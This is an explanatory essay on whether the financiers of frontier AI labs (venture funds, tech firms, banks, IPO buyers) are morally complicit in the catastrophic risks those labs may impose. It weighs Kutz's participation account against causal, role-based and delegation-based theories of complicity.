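# Complicity and the financing of frontier AI: are investors to blame for the risks their money helps create?

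## Who pays for frontier AI, and what a charge of complicity claims

Complicity is responsibility for playing a secondary part in a wrong whose main perpetrator, called the principal, is someone else. If a woman lends a burglar a ladder, knowing what he wants it for, the burglar is the principal. She does not commit the burglary, but most people would say she shares the blame. Philosophers and lawyers have developed the idea mostly by studying crimes, wars and dealings with brutal regimes.

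The same idea can apply to investors in artificial intelligence. Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity, as NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* recounts. Building these systems is very expensive, and much of the money comes from outside the labs. Financiers, meaning anyone who supplies capital to a venture or holds a financial claim on it, include shareholders, lenders, funds and ordinary savers. Many of them do not particularly want advanced AI to be built. If the labs are doing something wrong, do their financiers share in it?

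### How capital reaches a lab

OpenAI's losses show why the labs need financiers. It reported an operating loss of around $13.5 billion for one quarter of 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, which draws on the Financial Times. A company losing that much has to borrow, sell shares or shrink.

The earliest money usually comes from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to repay the losses many times over. Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models, raised €105 million this way in June 2023, within weeks of its founding. An investor at that stage is backing a few people and a plan, with no product to inspect.

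Large technology firms supply much bigger amounts. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that Amazon would invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion each. These investors often sell to the lab as well. The Information describes Nvidia's stake as a way to fend off competition and lock in growth, since OpenAI spends money on Nvidia's chips, and the stakes of Microsoft and Amazon as a way to win cloud business. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI's public benefit corporation, and OpenAI has agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. On this reading, a supplier can fund a lab without caring much what the lab builds, as long as it uses the supplier's equipment. The supplier may still know what the lab is building. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157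 billion funding round*, $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Amazon had evidently considered where the research might lead, whether or not it wanted that outcome.

In a late private round, a large company sells new shares to selected investors without listing on an exchange. OpenAI's February deal grew into such a round. By the end of March 2026 it had reached $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion, and the buyers were no longer only technology firms. The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation* lists venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia alongside Singapore's state investor Temasek, funds affiliated with BlackRock, and accounts that T. Rowe Price advises. Individuals put in more than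 $3 billion through their banks. OpenAI has since found it harder to raise money. In September 2026 it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the time of TechCentral.ie's report, after Anthropic's listing, it had cut those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion.

Lenders, unlike shareholders, are owed a fixed return and do not own part of the company. OpenAI has a credit line of about $4.7 billion from a group of banks, which it had not drawn on when the March round closed. SpaceX, the rocket company that has owned xAI since the two merged in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), has borrowed more. It priced $25 billion of bonds in June 2026 and later that year arranged a further loan, described in Bloomberg's *SpaceX seeks at least $32 billion in debt sale*. In that deal, bondholders lend to a separate company, which buys Nvidia chips and leases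 them to SpaceX for about five years. SpaceX's lease payments cover the bonds, and the debt stays off its own balance sheet. The bond sale went through at $32 billion, and SpaceX must keep paying even if the chips break down, according to Sada El-Balad's *أيلون ماسك يقترض 40 مليار دولار لشراء رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language report that cites Bloomberg.

The last route is a stock-market listing, in which a company offers shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion each; AMD, $2.5 billion; Microsoft,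 Broadcom and Micron, $1 billion each; and TSMC, $500 million. Most of the seven make chips, and some already sell to Anthropic.

The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to list. That is right only if SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, does not count as one. People who bought SpaceX shares that month for its rocket business also acquired a stake in a frontier lab. Which of the two listings is the largest on record depends on whether the extra shares taken up by the underwriters, the banks that manage the sale, are counted. SpaceX initially raised about $75 billion, and these shares brought its total to $85.7 billion, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, and its underwriters hold a similar option that could bring its total to $93.5 billion.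 OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026 but then postponed it, and is now expected to list in the first half of 2027.

Investors who buy new securities on the primary market give their money to the company that issues them, while those who buy existing securities on the secondary market pay the investors who are selling them.

Anthropic's listing included both primary and secondary sales. About 956.4 million of the shares were new and raised some $79.4 billion for the company before fees. Existing holders sold the other 23.6 million and received roughly $2 billion, between 2% and 3% of what buyers paid. Once trading opened, nearly all sales were secondary. Someone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 paid another investor, perhaps one of the employees whom Anthropic allowed to sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. That buyer owns the same kind of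 share as someone who paid $83 in the offering, but the purchase gave Anthropic no money.

Money that does reach a lab goes largely into what makes its models stronger. Anthropic has said that it will spend the proceeds on operating costs, computing and infrastructure, and staff, among other things. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a general chain in which finance enables infrastructure, and infrastructure shapes what AI systems can do. The chain is a conceptual framework that he has not tested against data, so we cannot use it to estimate how much capability a billion dollars buys. But it does explain why someone worried about capability might look at the people who pay for it.

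### What a charge of complicity claims

To accuse a financier of complicity is to make five claims at once:

1. There is a principal, an agent who commits the main wrong. In this case it would be the lab.
2. What the principal does is wrong. A bad outcome is not enough, since bad outcomes can follow from blameless acts.
3. There is a secondary agent, distinct from the principal: the bank, fund, company or person who supplied the capital.
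4. A link connects the secondary agent to the wrong. The usual candidate is a contribution, an act that causes the wrong or might cause it to happen or go further, though some philosophers look to membership in a shared undertaking instead.
5. The secondary agent had a certain state of mind, such as intending to help, knowing that the money would help, or failing to ask when there was good reason to ask.

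If any of the five is missing, the charge fails. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, discuss a classic case, that of a postman in Nazi Germany whose deliveries included death sentences and plans for the Holocaust. The argument is entirely about how much his deliveries mattered and what he knew about their contents, since nobody doubts the principal or the wrong.

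With AI finance, by contrast, the lab and the financier are easy to name, but the wrong is in dispute. The link between the money and the lab also varies with the form of finance. Nvidia's $10 billion went to Anthropic, whereas someone who bought shares on the first day of trading paid the shareholder who sold them. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reported that investors asked for more shares than were on sale, so even a buyer in the offering itself may doubt that her money made a difference. If she hadn't bought, someone else would probably have taken her allocation. Philosophers disagree about whether that clears her, largely because they disagree about what kind of link complicity requires.

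Complicity is easy to confuse with other kinds of responsibility. An owner who decides which models the lab trains and when it releases them is a co-principal. The lab's conduct is partly his own, so calling him complicit would understate his role. Lepora and Goodin distinguish co-principals, who commit a wrong together, from people who contribute to someone else's wrong. They also distinguish both groups from people who contribute nothing overt but in some way acknowledge and accept what is going on.

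A person can also help to cause harm innocently. Suppose a bank lends money for an office building, and the tenant lies about its business and runs dangerous experiments there. The loan helped make the experiments possible, but the bank had no reason to suspect anything, so we wouldn't call it complicit. If it had seen warning signs and chosen not to investigate, it might be.

Failing to prevent harm is also different from complicity. A wealthy person who has never invested in AI and does nothing to stop the labs may be open to criticism for inaction, but he has not taken part in anything the labs do. The boundary is harder to draw for a shareholder who could object but stays silent, because she owns part of a lab and also fails to act.

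A finding of complicity does not settle whether the financier acted wrongly. Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree and argue that contributing to another's wrong "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". The standard example is Oskar Schindler, the German industrialist who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. Because complicity can be justified, they set the threshold for it very low. A person who crosses it has a case to answer but may be able to justify what they did. The reviewer of their book in *Ethics & International Affairs* expects some readers to find this too liberal, or too concerned with consequences, and to want some regimes and trades ruled out altogether. Another problem, for a subject like finance, is that the low threshold may mean both Nvidia and a saver with fifty dollars in a technology fund have a case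 to answer, so nearly everything depends on judging how deeply each is involved.

Whether a financier is to blame also does not settle what she owes. Blame is a judgement on a person's conduct and depends heavily on what she knew and wanted. A duty to repair is a duty to do something for the victims, such as compensating them, and it can arise without fault. If a car's brakes fail despite regular servicing and the car demolishes a neighbour's wall, the driver is not to blame, yet many people would expect him to see that the wall is rebuilt. A person can also deserve blame when there is no damage to repair, as with a getaway driver who waits outside a bank for robbers who never turn up.

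If the financiers of AI are to blame at all, they are at present closer to the getaway driver, because the feared catastrophe has not happened and there are no victims to compensate. If it did happen, most of them would have little legal liability. Shareholders in a limited company ordinarily can't lose more than they paid for their shares, so if the damage exceeded what the company was worth, victims would have nobody to sue for the rest. Shareholders might still have a moral obligation that goes beyond their legal liability.

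### Whether there is a wrong at all

Everything above depends on the second of the five claims. If a lab's conduct is permissible, its financiers have nothing to be complicit in, no matter how much they invested or what they knew.

The wrong that investors may be complicit in is that the labs expose people to a risk of catastrophe without their consent. It is a separate problem to explain why a mere risk would wrong anyone. But the accusation has serious backers. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

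The labs deny the accusation while acknowledging the danger. Anthropic's prospectus mentions catastrophic risk. In a September 2026 essay quoted by NPR, Amodei argued that refusing to build the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, that building it too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic had looked for a middle way. Other people reject the accusation because they think the talk of catastrophe is far-fetched. If they are right, the labs aren't imposing a serious risk on anyone.

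Amodei's defence depends on the claims that someone worse would build the technology if Anthropic did not, and that Anthropic is building it carefully enough. He has a large financial interest in both claims, which is a reason to check the argument but does not refute it. In the same essay he urged the whole industry to slow down, and wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes badly wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the race between the labs "a bad thing" and asked for more caution. A critic can fairly answer that the labs, by their own account, are moving faster than is safe. That does not show that each lab is acting wrongly, because if one slowed down alone, the danger might stay the same or grow. Reasonable people still disagree sharply over the central question, whether a dangerous race excuses those who take part in it.

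The defence also covers only labs that meet its conditions. A company that cut its safety testing to release a model sooner could not defend itself by pointing to the care Anthropic takes. One lab may therefore commit a principal wrong when another does not, and an investor who holds shares in several labs could be complicit in the conduct of only some of them.

A lab's justification for imposing a risk is easily confused with a financier's justification for investing in the lab. If the lab is justified, it does no wrong, and the charge of complicity against its financiers fails. If the lab is not justified but a financier had good reason to invest, such as hoping to use her influence to make it more careful, she has still contributed to a wrong. She can answer the charge by giving her reason, but she is obliged to give it.

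An intermediate position is that imposing the risk is a pro tanto wrong, meaning it counts against the act but can be outweighed, and that the benefits of AI do outweigh it. The lab would then be acting permissibly on balance, and it would be hard to blame anyone for paying for it. The people at risk could still have a complaint, because nobody asked them. They might be owed protection or a share of the benefits, and a financier who had done nothing blameworthy might be among those who owe it.

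## Complicity by taking part, on Kutz's account

In *Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000) argues that people are accountable for the wrongs they take part in, whether or not they make a difference to them. Suppose a lab does wrong by exposing people to a risk of catastrophe. On Kutz's view, an investor can't clear herself just by showing that her money changed nothing because someone else would have bought the shares. Being accountable may mean deserving blame, but it may only mean having to help repair the damage. One of Kutz's opening examples is a person who owns stock in a company doing business in a country that jails political dissenters.

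### Dresden and three common principles

Kutz starts from three principles that most people accept. Magdalena Smith (2014), in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, lists them:

- Individual difference: a person is accountable for a harm only if her own conduct made a difference to whether it happened.
- Control: she is responsible for a harm only if she could control whether it happened.
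- Autonomy: she is not responsible for harm that other people cause, unless she induced or forced them to cause it.

These three principles work well enough when one person injures another, but badly when thousands of people do something terrible together. Kutz's test case is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when British and American aircraft started a firestorm that killed about 25,000 people. The city would still have burned if any one plane had been missing. No ordinary airman could have stopped the raid, and none forced the other crews to fly. If the principles are right, no airman is accountable for the firestorm, although the airmen together caused it.

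Kutz drew on the testimony of people involved in the raid. They felt accountable, and in his reading the feeling came from what they had done together and did not depend on working out how much each had contributed.

An investor in a frontier lab can appeal to the same three principles. Her investment probably made no difference to how much the lab raised, she doesn't control which models it trains, and its staff would train them without her urging. Amazon would find the last point harder to make, because part of the investment it promised OpenAI depends on the lab reaching certain milestones, which looks much like an inducement.

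### Joint action and the Complicity Principle

To explain why the airmen are accountable, Kutz needs an account of acting together. As Smith explains, his account has only two conditions. First, each person must have a participatory intention, which is an intention to do their part in something a group does together. Second, these intentions must overlap, so that the participants share some end. If two friends want to go out to dinner together, but one insists on a French restaurant and the other on a Vietnamese one, there is no dinner that both intend.

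Kutz illustrates the conditions with a bank robbery. The driver knows that he is helping with a robbery, but not that the target is a bank. A gun dealer sold the robbers a shotgun without checking his customer's police record, which he should have done. The driver and the others all intend to do their part in a robbery, so he has joined in at least that much. The dealer made the crime possible but intended only to sell a gun, so he did not take part, though he may be to blame for carelessness. A bank that lends to a lab without asking what the money is for resembles the dealer more than the driver.

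The Complicity Principle, which Herlinde Pauer-Studer quotes in full in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), builds on this account of joint action. I am accountable for other people's conduct when "I intentionally participate in the wrong they do or harm they cause" (the basis). I am accountable for the harm or wrong we do together, "independently of the actual ..." (the object). An airman who bombed Dresden is therefore accountable for the whole firestorm, not only for the streets his own bombs hit.

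This makes the airman one author of the raid among many, not its sole author. Pauer-Studer illustrates the difference with a picnic. If I buy the wine by myself, Kutz calls me the exclusive author of that act. I am an inclusive author of the picnic, because I can claim it only as one of several people who had it. Since I bought the wine for the sake of the picnic, that purpose connects me to the whole event even if there was already plenty to drink.

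Kutz's account also doesn't make all participants equally guilty. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of the same book, Kutz (2000) treats a participatory intention as a "threshold condition". Anyone who meets it is accountable in some form, but the form depends on their position and their relation to the victims. Smith compares this to a relay team disqualified because one runner dropped the baton. All four runners are out of the race, but the one who dropped it will get most of the criticism.

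### Taking part without wanting the result

Someone can participate without wanting the group to succeed. Smith gives the example of an employee who cares only about her job and her salary. Her work still advances the company's ends, and she knows that this is its purpose. Kutz's doctoral dissertation, *Complicity: Collective Action in Ethics and Law*, criticised earlier theories of collective responsibility for assuming that members are wholeheartedly committed to a local group effort, which most people who work for large organisations are not.

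Pauer-Studer recounts two cases that Kutz uses to test how far people can distance themselves from a project they work on without being committed to it. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. He is sceptical about the company's aims but keeps working with it, and Kutz counts him as a participant. Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department, researching technology that the military will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she cannot coherently intend the work while disowning the project.

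Investors often say that they only want the return. On Kutz's theory this cannot be a complete defence, just as it cannot be for an employee who only wants the salary. But it doesn't follow that an investor is a participant. The employee does tasks that the company assigns to her, and it is not obvious that someone who buys a share does.

### The argument against a profit-seeking investor

The case against an investor who wants only to make money runs as follows:

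1. A lab wrongs people if it exposes them to a risk of catastrophe without their consent.
2. It exposes them to that risk by building and releasing very capable models, which many people do together.
3. An investor who buys the lab's shares for profit intends to do a part in this joint work, by helping to pay for it.
4. Her end overlaps with those of the other participants, since they all mean the lab to build its models and sell them.
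5. Anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for it, whatever difference she makes.

She is therefore accountable for what the lab does, even if she has no interest in AI.

The argument's first premise is undefended. The case also differs from Dresden, where the crews meant to burn the city, because nobody at a lab means to cause a catastrophe. This difference matters less than it seems to, because the alleged wrong is exposing people to risk, and labs do that by training and releasing the models. An investor may prefer to describe her act as putting money into a software company. But as Pauer-Studer points out, we can hardly let the accused choose the description, since she will naturally choose a favourable one.

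The case is harder when the investor knew nothing about the wrong, as when a lab secretly falsifies its safety tests. Smith discusses two men who agree to paint a house together. One saves money by buying stolen paint and doesn't tell the other. On Michael Bratman's and Scott Shapiro's theories of shared action, the unknowing painter is not complicit, because he would have refused to join in if he had known. On Smith's reading of Kutz, he is still morally tainted, because working with someone else increased what he could do and he has to accept the risk that came with it. That seems harsh on the painter, but less harsh on investors whose company has told them in its prospectus that its product might be catastrophic.

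The premise most open to doubt is that the investor intends to do a part in the lab's work. Someone who bets on a horse wants it to win but isn't taking part in the race, whereas the owner who pays for the horse's training is. A venture capitalist who funds a lab's first computers resembles the owner. Someone who buys the lab's shares from another investor is closer to the bettor, although shareholders usually get a vote.

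The overlap of ends is easier to establish, at least in part. Smith grants that shareholders and companies share an interest in growing profits. But a person can want the same thing as someone else without intending to help bring it about, as the gambler does.

### Four people who buy the same shares

Suppose four people each invest $10,000 in a frontier lab. We could find out what each intends by asking what she would do if the lab stopped building more capable models but kept selling the ones it had.

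The first investor believes in the lab's mission. She thinks advanced AI will cure diseases, wants this lab to build it, and sees her money as her contribution. She would feel let down if the lab gave up on that goal, even if its share price rose. She has a participatory intention on any reading, and if the lab is doing wrong, she is accountable for it. Her good motives may affect how harshly we judge her, but she is still a participant.

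The second investor wants a profit and has read the prospectus. She expects to earn it because the lab will use investors' money to train better models, and she would probably sell if the lab stopped. If she bought new shares, the argument against her is plausible, because it is hard to explain her purchase without mentioning the lab's project. Her position is then close to Miriam's. The argument is doubtful if she bought from another shareholder, since she may have done nothing more than bet that the lab would succeed.

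The third buys in the morning and sells in the afternoon because she thinks other traders will push the price up. She would react to news that the lab had given up, but only as she would to any other news that moves prices. Her plan doesn't depend on what the lab intends to do next year. She is not taking part in the lab's work, so Kutz's principle gives no reason to hold her accountable for it.

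The fourth investor buys as a hedge. She is an illustrator who expects AI to destroy her income, and the shares will pay her something if it does. She would be glad if the lab gave up. Her purchase serves a similar purpose to fire insurance, and people who insure against fires don't take part in them, so on balance she is not a participant either. Yet if she bought in the public offering, her money went to the lab just as the believer's did. It seems odd that she should bear no responsibility when she knew where the money was going. Her case is easier to handle on Lepora and Goodin's theory, which considers knowing contribution.

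So Kutz's test sorts these people by how they understand what they are doing, and only indirectly by where their money goes. This gives plausible results for the believer and the day trader, but many people will find the result for the illustrator too lenient.

### What Kutz concludes about shareholders

In a later chapter of the book, *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability*, Kutz (2000) discusses shareholders' civil liability for a company's torts, which are wrongs that entitle the victim to compensation. His verdict is milder than the argument above suggests. Smith reports that Kutz sees shareholders as intentional participants in the company but not as blameworthy, because "they have done nothing wrong by purchasing stock". They are still accountable "in the domain of repair for the company's accidents" when the company cannot meet valid claims against it. Each would pay in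 proportion to the number of shares they hold. On Smith's reading there is no upper limit, which would remove the protection that shareholders in a limited company now have.

Smith objects that this treats all shareholders alike, regardless of what they knew or how much influence they had. Treating them alike also fits poorly with Kutz's own claim that accountability varies with a person's position. A fund that owns a tenth of a lab and meets its directors is in a very different position from someone with three shares.

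The verdict also covers only accidents, and it is unclear whether an AI catastrophe would count as one. It would be an accident in the sense that nobody intended it, but companies can foresee harms that nobody intends. Smith cites the more than 7,000 oil spills in the Niger Delta between 1970 and 2000. Each may have been an accident, but an oil company operating there in 1999 had good reason to expect another.

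Kutz doesn't blame the shareholders because he thinks they did nothing wrong by buying stock. That is persuasive when a company's ordinary business is acceptable and the harm comes from a mishap, such as a burst storage tank at a chemical firm. If labs are justified in running the risks they do, a catastrophe would be the same sort of event on a far larger scale, and their shareholders would owe repair without deserving blame. But if running the risk is itself wrong, then the wrong is part of the ordinary business that new shareholders paid for. Kutz's reason for not blaming them no longer applies, and his own Complicity Principle points towards blaming those who participated knowingly.

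A duty to repair is of limited use here. Even a sum in the trillions might not cover a large catastrophe, and in the worst cases nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Smith also notes that Kutz is concerned with deeds already done. Kutz's verdict on shareholders therefore gives them no duties before the damage occurs, when their money could contribute to it.

### Do investors take part in the company or in the market?

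Smith accepts Kutz's theory but thinks he misapplies it. She argues that shareholders participate in the stock market, not in the companies whose shares they hold. Many never choose a particular company, because a fund or a pension scheme chooses for them. Others buy to spread their risk, to back a long-term trend such as an ageing population, or to exploit patterns in prices. She suggests that fewer than a quarter of investors may try to evaluate a company's plans.

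She also doubts that owning a share makes someone a member of the company. Shareholders own shares, but the company is a legal person and owns itself. They can vote on resolutions, but few do, and American boards don't have to follow the result. Shareholders also usually contribute nothing, since most buy on the secondary market. Some companies list mainly so that their founders can sell their shares.

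This argument is convincing for the day trader, and for most people who buy shares in a large, profitable company that does not need their money. It is much less convincing for investors in frontier labs. The firms that joined OpenAI's March round chose one company and gave it money to spend, and Nvidia did the same with Anthropic. Anthropic's listing also was not mainly a way for its founders to cash out.

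Smith concedes that demand from ordinary buyers keeps a company's share price high, which lets the company issue new shares on better terms. She sets this aside because she has takeovers in mind, and takeovers are a small part of what most companies do. The concession matters more for labs, because they repeatedly raise capital to pay for computing. Someone who buys a lab's existing shares therefore helps it a little, although helping is not the same as intending to do one's part.

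Her alternative also has a problem. The market's end, as she describes it, is an orderly place to buy and sell stocks. There is nothing wrong with that end, so taking part in the market cannot make anyone complicit in a wrong. Smith instead holds shareholders responsible for any gains they receive from wrongdoing. For example, those who profited from banks' misconduct before the financial crisis would repay taxpayers up to the amount they gained. This may be right, but it bases responsibility on benefit rather than on the shared intention Smith started with. In discussing shared responsibility for financial wrongdoing, Sepinwall (2021) treats accounts based on benefit separately from those based on shared intention.

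Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, raises a related difficulty about people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. Kutz's principle concerns what we do together, but the sweatshop is the company's doing. Consumers share no end beyond each getting what they want. The only thing they arguably do together is fail to resist the injustice, and hardly anyone shops to take part in that. Kutz's account might be widened to include participation in somebody else's ends, but this would abandon his idea of joint responsibility. It also wouldn't apply to most shoppers, because they don't intend to help the sweatshop.

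Kutz's principle applies more readily to shareholders than to shoppers. A shopper would be just as happy with a T-shirt from a decent factory, and she doesn't care whether the company that made hers succeeds. A shareholder gains only if this company does well, and her stake gives her a formal place in it. Still, the objection holds for investors who have no plan that involves the company's work, such as day traders.

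Lawford-Smith also argues that Kutz makes too many people accountable. In one example, Manu learns that his workmates want to play rugby in the park. As a contribution to the game, he clears the ground by shouting at some picnickers and spitting in their salad. If each participant is accountable for what every other participant does, the workmates are accountable for the spitting, which is absurd. By the same logic, if a shareholder threatened a journalist to protect the share price, the lab's engineers would be accountable for the threat.

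She points out that the principle could apply in only one direction, from the group's conduct to the person who joins in. Kutz can also reply that participants answer only for what the others do as members of the group, and spitting in salad is not part of playing rugby. Either reply would leave the argument against the investor intact, since that argument goes from the lab's conduct to the investor. Lawford-Smith's reason for turning to Lepora and Goodin instead is that consumers lack a shared end.

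### Roles instead of intentions

Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz is wrong to look for complicity in people's mental states. Kutz's reply to Miriam depends partly on the psychological claim that she could not sustain her description of herself, given what she does all day. But some people are good enough at rationalising or deceiving themselves to do so without feeling any tension. Kutz wants his conclusion to hold for them too, and Pauer-Studer doubts that an argument about mental states can show that it does.

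Pauer-Studer proposes looking at the norms of a person's role. Some rules guide a practice and others define it. A basketball player can commit a foul and remain a basketball player, but he can't reject the rules altogether and still claim to be playing. In the same way, a professional's role may depend on the principles of the institution that employs her. If those principles are corrupt, she can't coherently describe her own part as harmless, even if she sincerely believes it is. Pauer-Studer's main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge whose office depended on the norms of the SS.

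Pauer-Studer's account treats professional and amateur investors in AI differently. A venture fund partner who sits on a lab's board has the role of making the lab grow, so she cannot say that she merely looks after other people's money. A day trader's role is in the market rather than in the lab, and someone with a few shares in a savings account barely has a role at all. The account is therefore better at explaining why insiders are complicit than at determining whether other investors are. It also leaves room for dispute about what a role requires. A fund manager might say that her job is to earn returns by any lawful means and that no particular company is essential to it.

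### Can someone be complicit without causing anything?

The most basic objection to Kutz is that people are responsible only for what they help to cause. In *Complicity and causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2006) asks how anyone can be implicated in wrongdoing she has no influence over. Petersson (2013) similarly says in *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* that when we hold a person to account for an event, we assume her acts help to explain it.

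Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies to Gardner. He accepts that the possibility of causing harm is part of why we hold accomplices liable in general. He argues that in a particular case it is enough that the accomplice's act might have made a difference. Someone who gives a burglar a spare set of tools is an accomplice even if the first set works perfectly. So is someone who supplies money in case a criminal scheme costs more than the criminal can afford. The paper is mainly about the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending abusive interrogations after 2001. Much of the abuse would probably have happened anyway, but Kutz does not think this clears the lawyers.

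His example of money in reserve closely resembles OpenAI's bank credit line, which the company had not drawn on by the end of March 2026. If OpenAI is doing wrong and the banks meant to play a part in its plans, the fact that the credit was unused would not excuse them on Kutz's view, because they had agreed to provide the money if needed. American criminal law would be more lenient because, as Kutz notes, it generally requires an accomplice to have the purpose of helping the crime. In Britain, it is enough to know that one's act will tend to help.

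Jensen (2020) argues that a participatory intention is not enough to make a person liable if it causes nothing. In his example, the lookout for a bank robbery falls asleep. The robbers kill two witnesses, and they would have done so even if she had stayed awake. Most people feel that she shares in the killings. Jensen suggests that this is because the robbers were relying on her, which made them bolder. He then changes the case so that everyone, including the lookout, knows in advance that she will sleep through the robbery, and her presence affects nobody's decision. In this version, it is hard to see what she is guilty of, apart from not calling the police.

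Jensen treats a firing squad in the same way. Five gang members shoot an innocent prisoner, and one of them doesn't know that he has a practice round. That shooter is still guilty, because he tried to kill and had every reason to expect that he would. Jensen thinks the shooter would be little more than a bystander if he had known for certain that his rifle would not fire.

Jensen and Kutz are closer than they look. Jensen allows that creating a threat can make a person guilty even when the harm never follows, and Kutz requires an act that might have contributed to the harm. Both would hold the supplier of spare burglary tools responsible, and probably the banks behind the credit line, but neither has much reason to blame the day trader.

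Kutz's and Jensen's accounts differ on the believer who buys her shares from another investor. She wants to show her support for the lab, and Kutz allows people to participate by expressing their membership of a group, as voters do in an election. Jensen would compare her to a sports fan, who has no share in her team's victory however loudly she cheers. If her purchase does nothing for the lab, Jensen's answer seems better. It would be strange to say she had helped to endanger anyone, though we might think less of her for supporting a reckless company.

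Jensen's objection does less to excuse someone who bought new shares in an oversubscribed offering. Another buyer would have replaced her, but her money did go to the lab. She is like a member of the firing squad who fired a live round, and who is one of the people who killed the prisoner even though the prisoner would have died without that shot.

More recent work is divided. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, would abolish accomplice liability as a separate category of criminal law, whatever mental state it requires. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, agrees that causation explains most of the standard cases but thinks some genuine complicity remains. He argues that one person can be liable for another's wrong to the extent that she authorised the other to act at her behest. A shareholder would be complicit in this way only if the company acts for her, which is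 the idea behind the theory of delegation that Martin Sandbu has applied to investors.

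## Does the company act on the investor's behalf? Shareholders and lenders compared

Sandbu (2012), in *Stakeholder Duties*, argues that shareholders are generally complicit in what a company does because it acts on their behalf. Bondholders, who lend to the company by buying its tradable debt, generally are not complicit, although they may bear some lighter responsibility.

A 2003 report on ethical guidelines for Norway's state petroleum fund suggested that an investor's complicity might depend on whether it held shares or bonds. Policymakers there eventually decided that it did not.

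Sandbu assumes that the company has done something wrong and that its investors know what it does. He leaves aside people who invest through funds.

### The burglar and his backers

Sandbu imagines a skilled burglar, just out of jail, who can't afford the tools he needs. The burglar offers you two deals. You can lend him the money and be repaid with attractive interest in about three months, or you can give him the money in return for everything he steals, minus a reasonable salary for himself. The first deal resembles a bond and the second a share. Most people would hold you partly responsible for the burglaries either way. Sandbu has no strong intuition about which deal is worse, so he looks for an argument that could settle the question.

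If you finance a burglar, the obvious reason to blame you is that your money enables the burglar to work. The same enabling argument holds investors responsible for a company's wrongdoing to the extent that their financing makes it possible. If shares enable more wrongdoing than bonds do, shareholders are more responsible than bondholders.

It is hard to say whether shares or loans do more to enable a harmful project, since a million dollars buys the same things either way. Shares might do more because the company never has to repay the money. But owing interest puts a company under pressure to make money however it can, so a company financed by shares has more freedom to turn down unsavoury business. A lender could insist that its loan pay only for something harmless, but that would free other money for the harmful project.

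Sandbu thinks the comparison is pointless because, in a large capital market, no single investor enables anything. If one refuses to buy, the company can still raise the money from the others. Most trading also takes place on the secondary market, where the company receives nothing from buyers and may pay them dividends or interest.

A defender of the enabling argument could reply that investors enable the company as a group, and that each is responsible for doing something that helps when enough people do it. This might cover secondary buyers too, because people pay more for new shares if they know they can resell them. Sandbu answers that this argument would hold the wrong people responsible. Buying new shares helps a company far more than buying existing ones, so people who bought newly issued BP shares decades ago would be more responsible for the oil that fouled Louisiana's beaches in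 2010 than the people who held BP shares at the time. He finds this scarcely believable, and he also rejects the idea that investors are responsible because they profit.

He then changes the example. The burglar issues pieces of paper that promise payments to whoever holds them, in amounts as small as the buyer likes, and hundreds or thousands of people buy them. A police crackdown lowers the price of these claims, so you buy a one-cent claim from one of the holders, expecting to resell it at a profit when the crackdown ends. Your cent doesn't help the burglar, and you may never receive any of the loot. In these respects, you are like someone who invests in a maker of burglar alarms.

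Yet something still seems wrong with your investment. Sandbu suggests that you are "in on the act" because the burglar burgles partly on your behalf, which makes the burglary partly yours. This may be right, but the investment might instead seem wrong because we think badly of someone who is happy to bet on burglaries. The burglar also does nothing but steal, so we may not learn much from the example about companies whose business is mostly acceptable.

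### The delegation argument

Sandbu's own argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Investors are responsible for a company's wrongful acts to the degree that the company acts on their behalf in committing them.
2. Shareholders jointly delegate their agency to the company, as heirs to the rights of the people who set it up. Bondholders never do this.
3. Shareholders therefore bear a heavier responsibility than bondholders.

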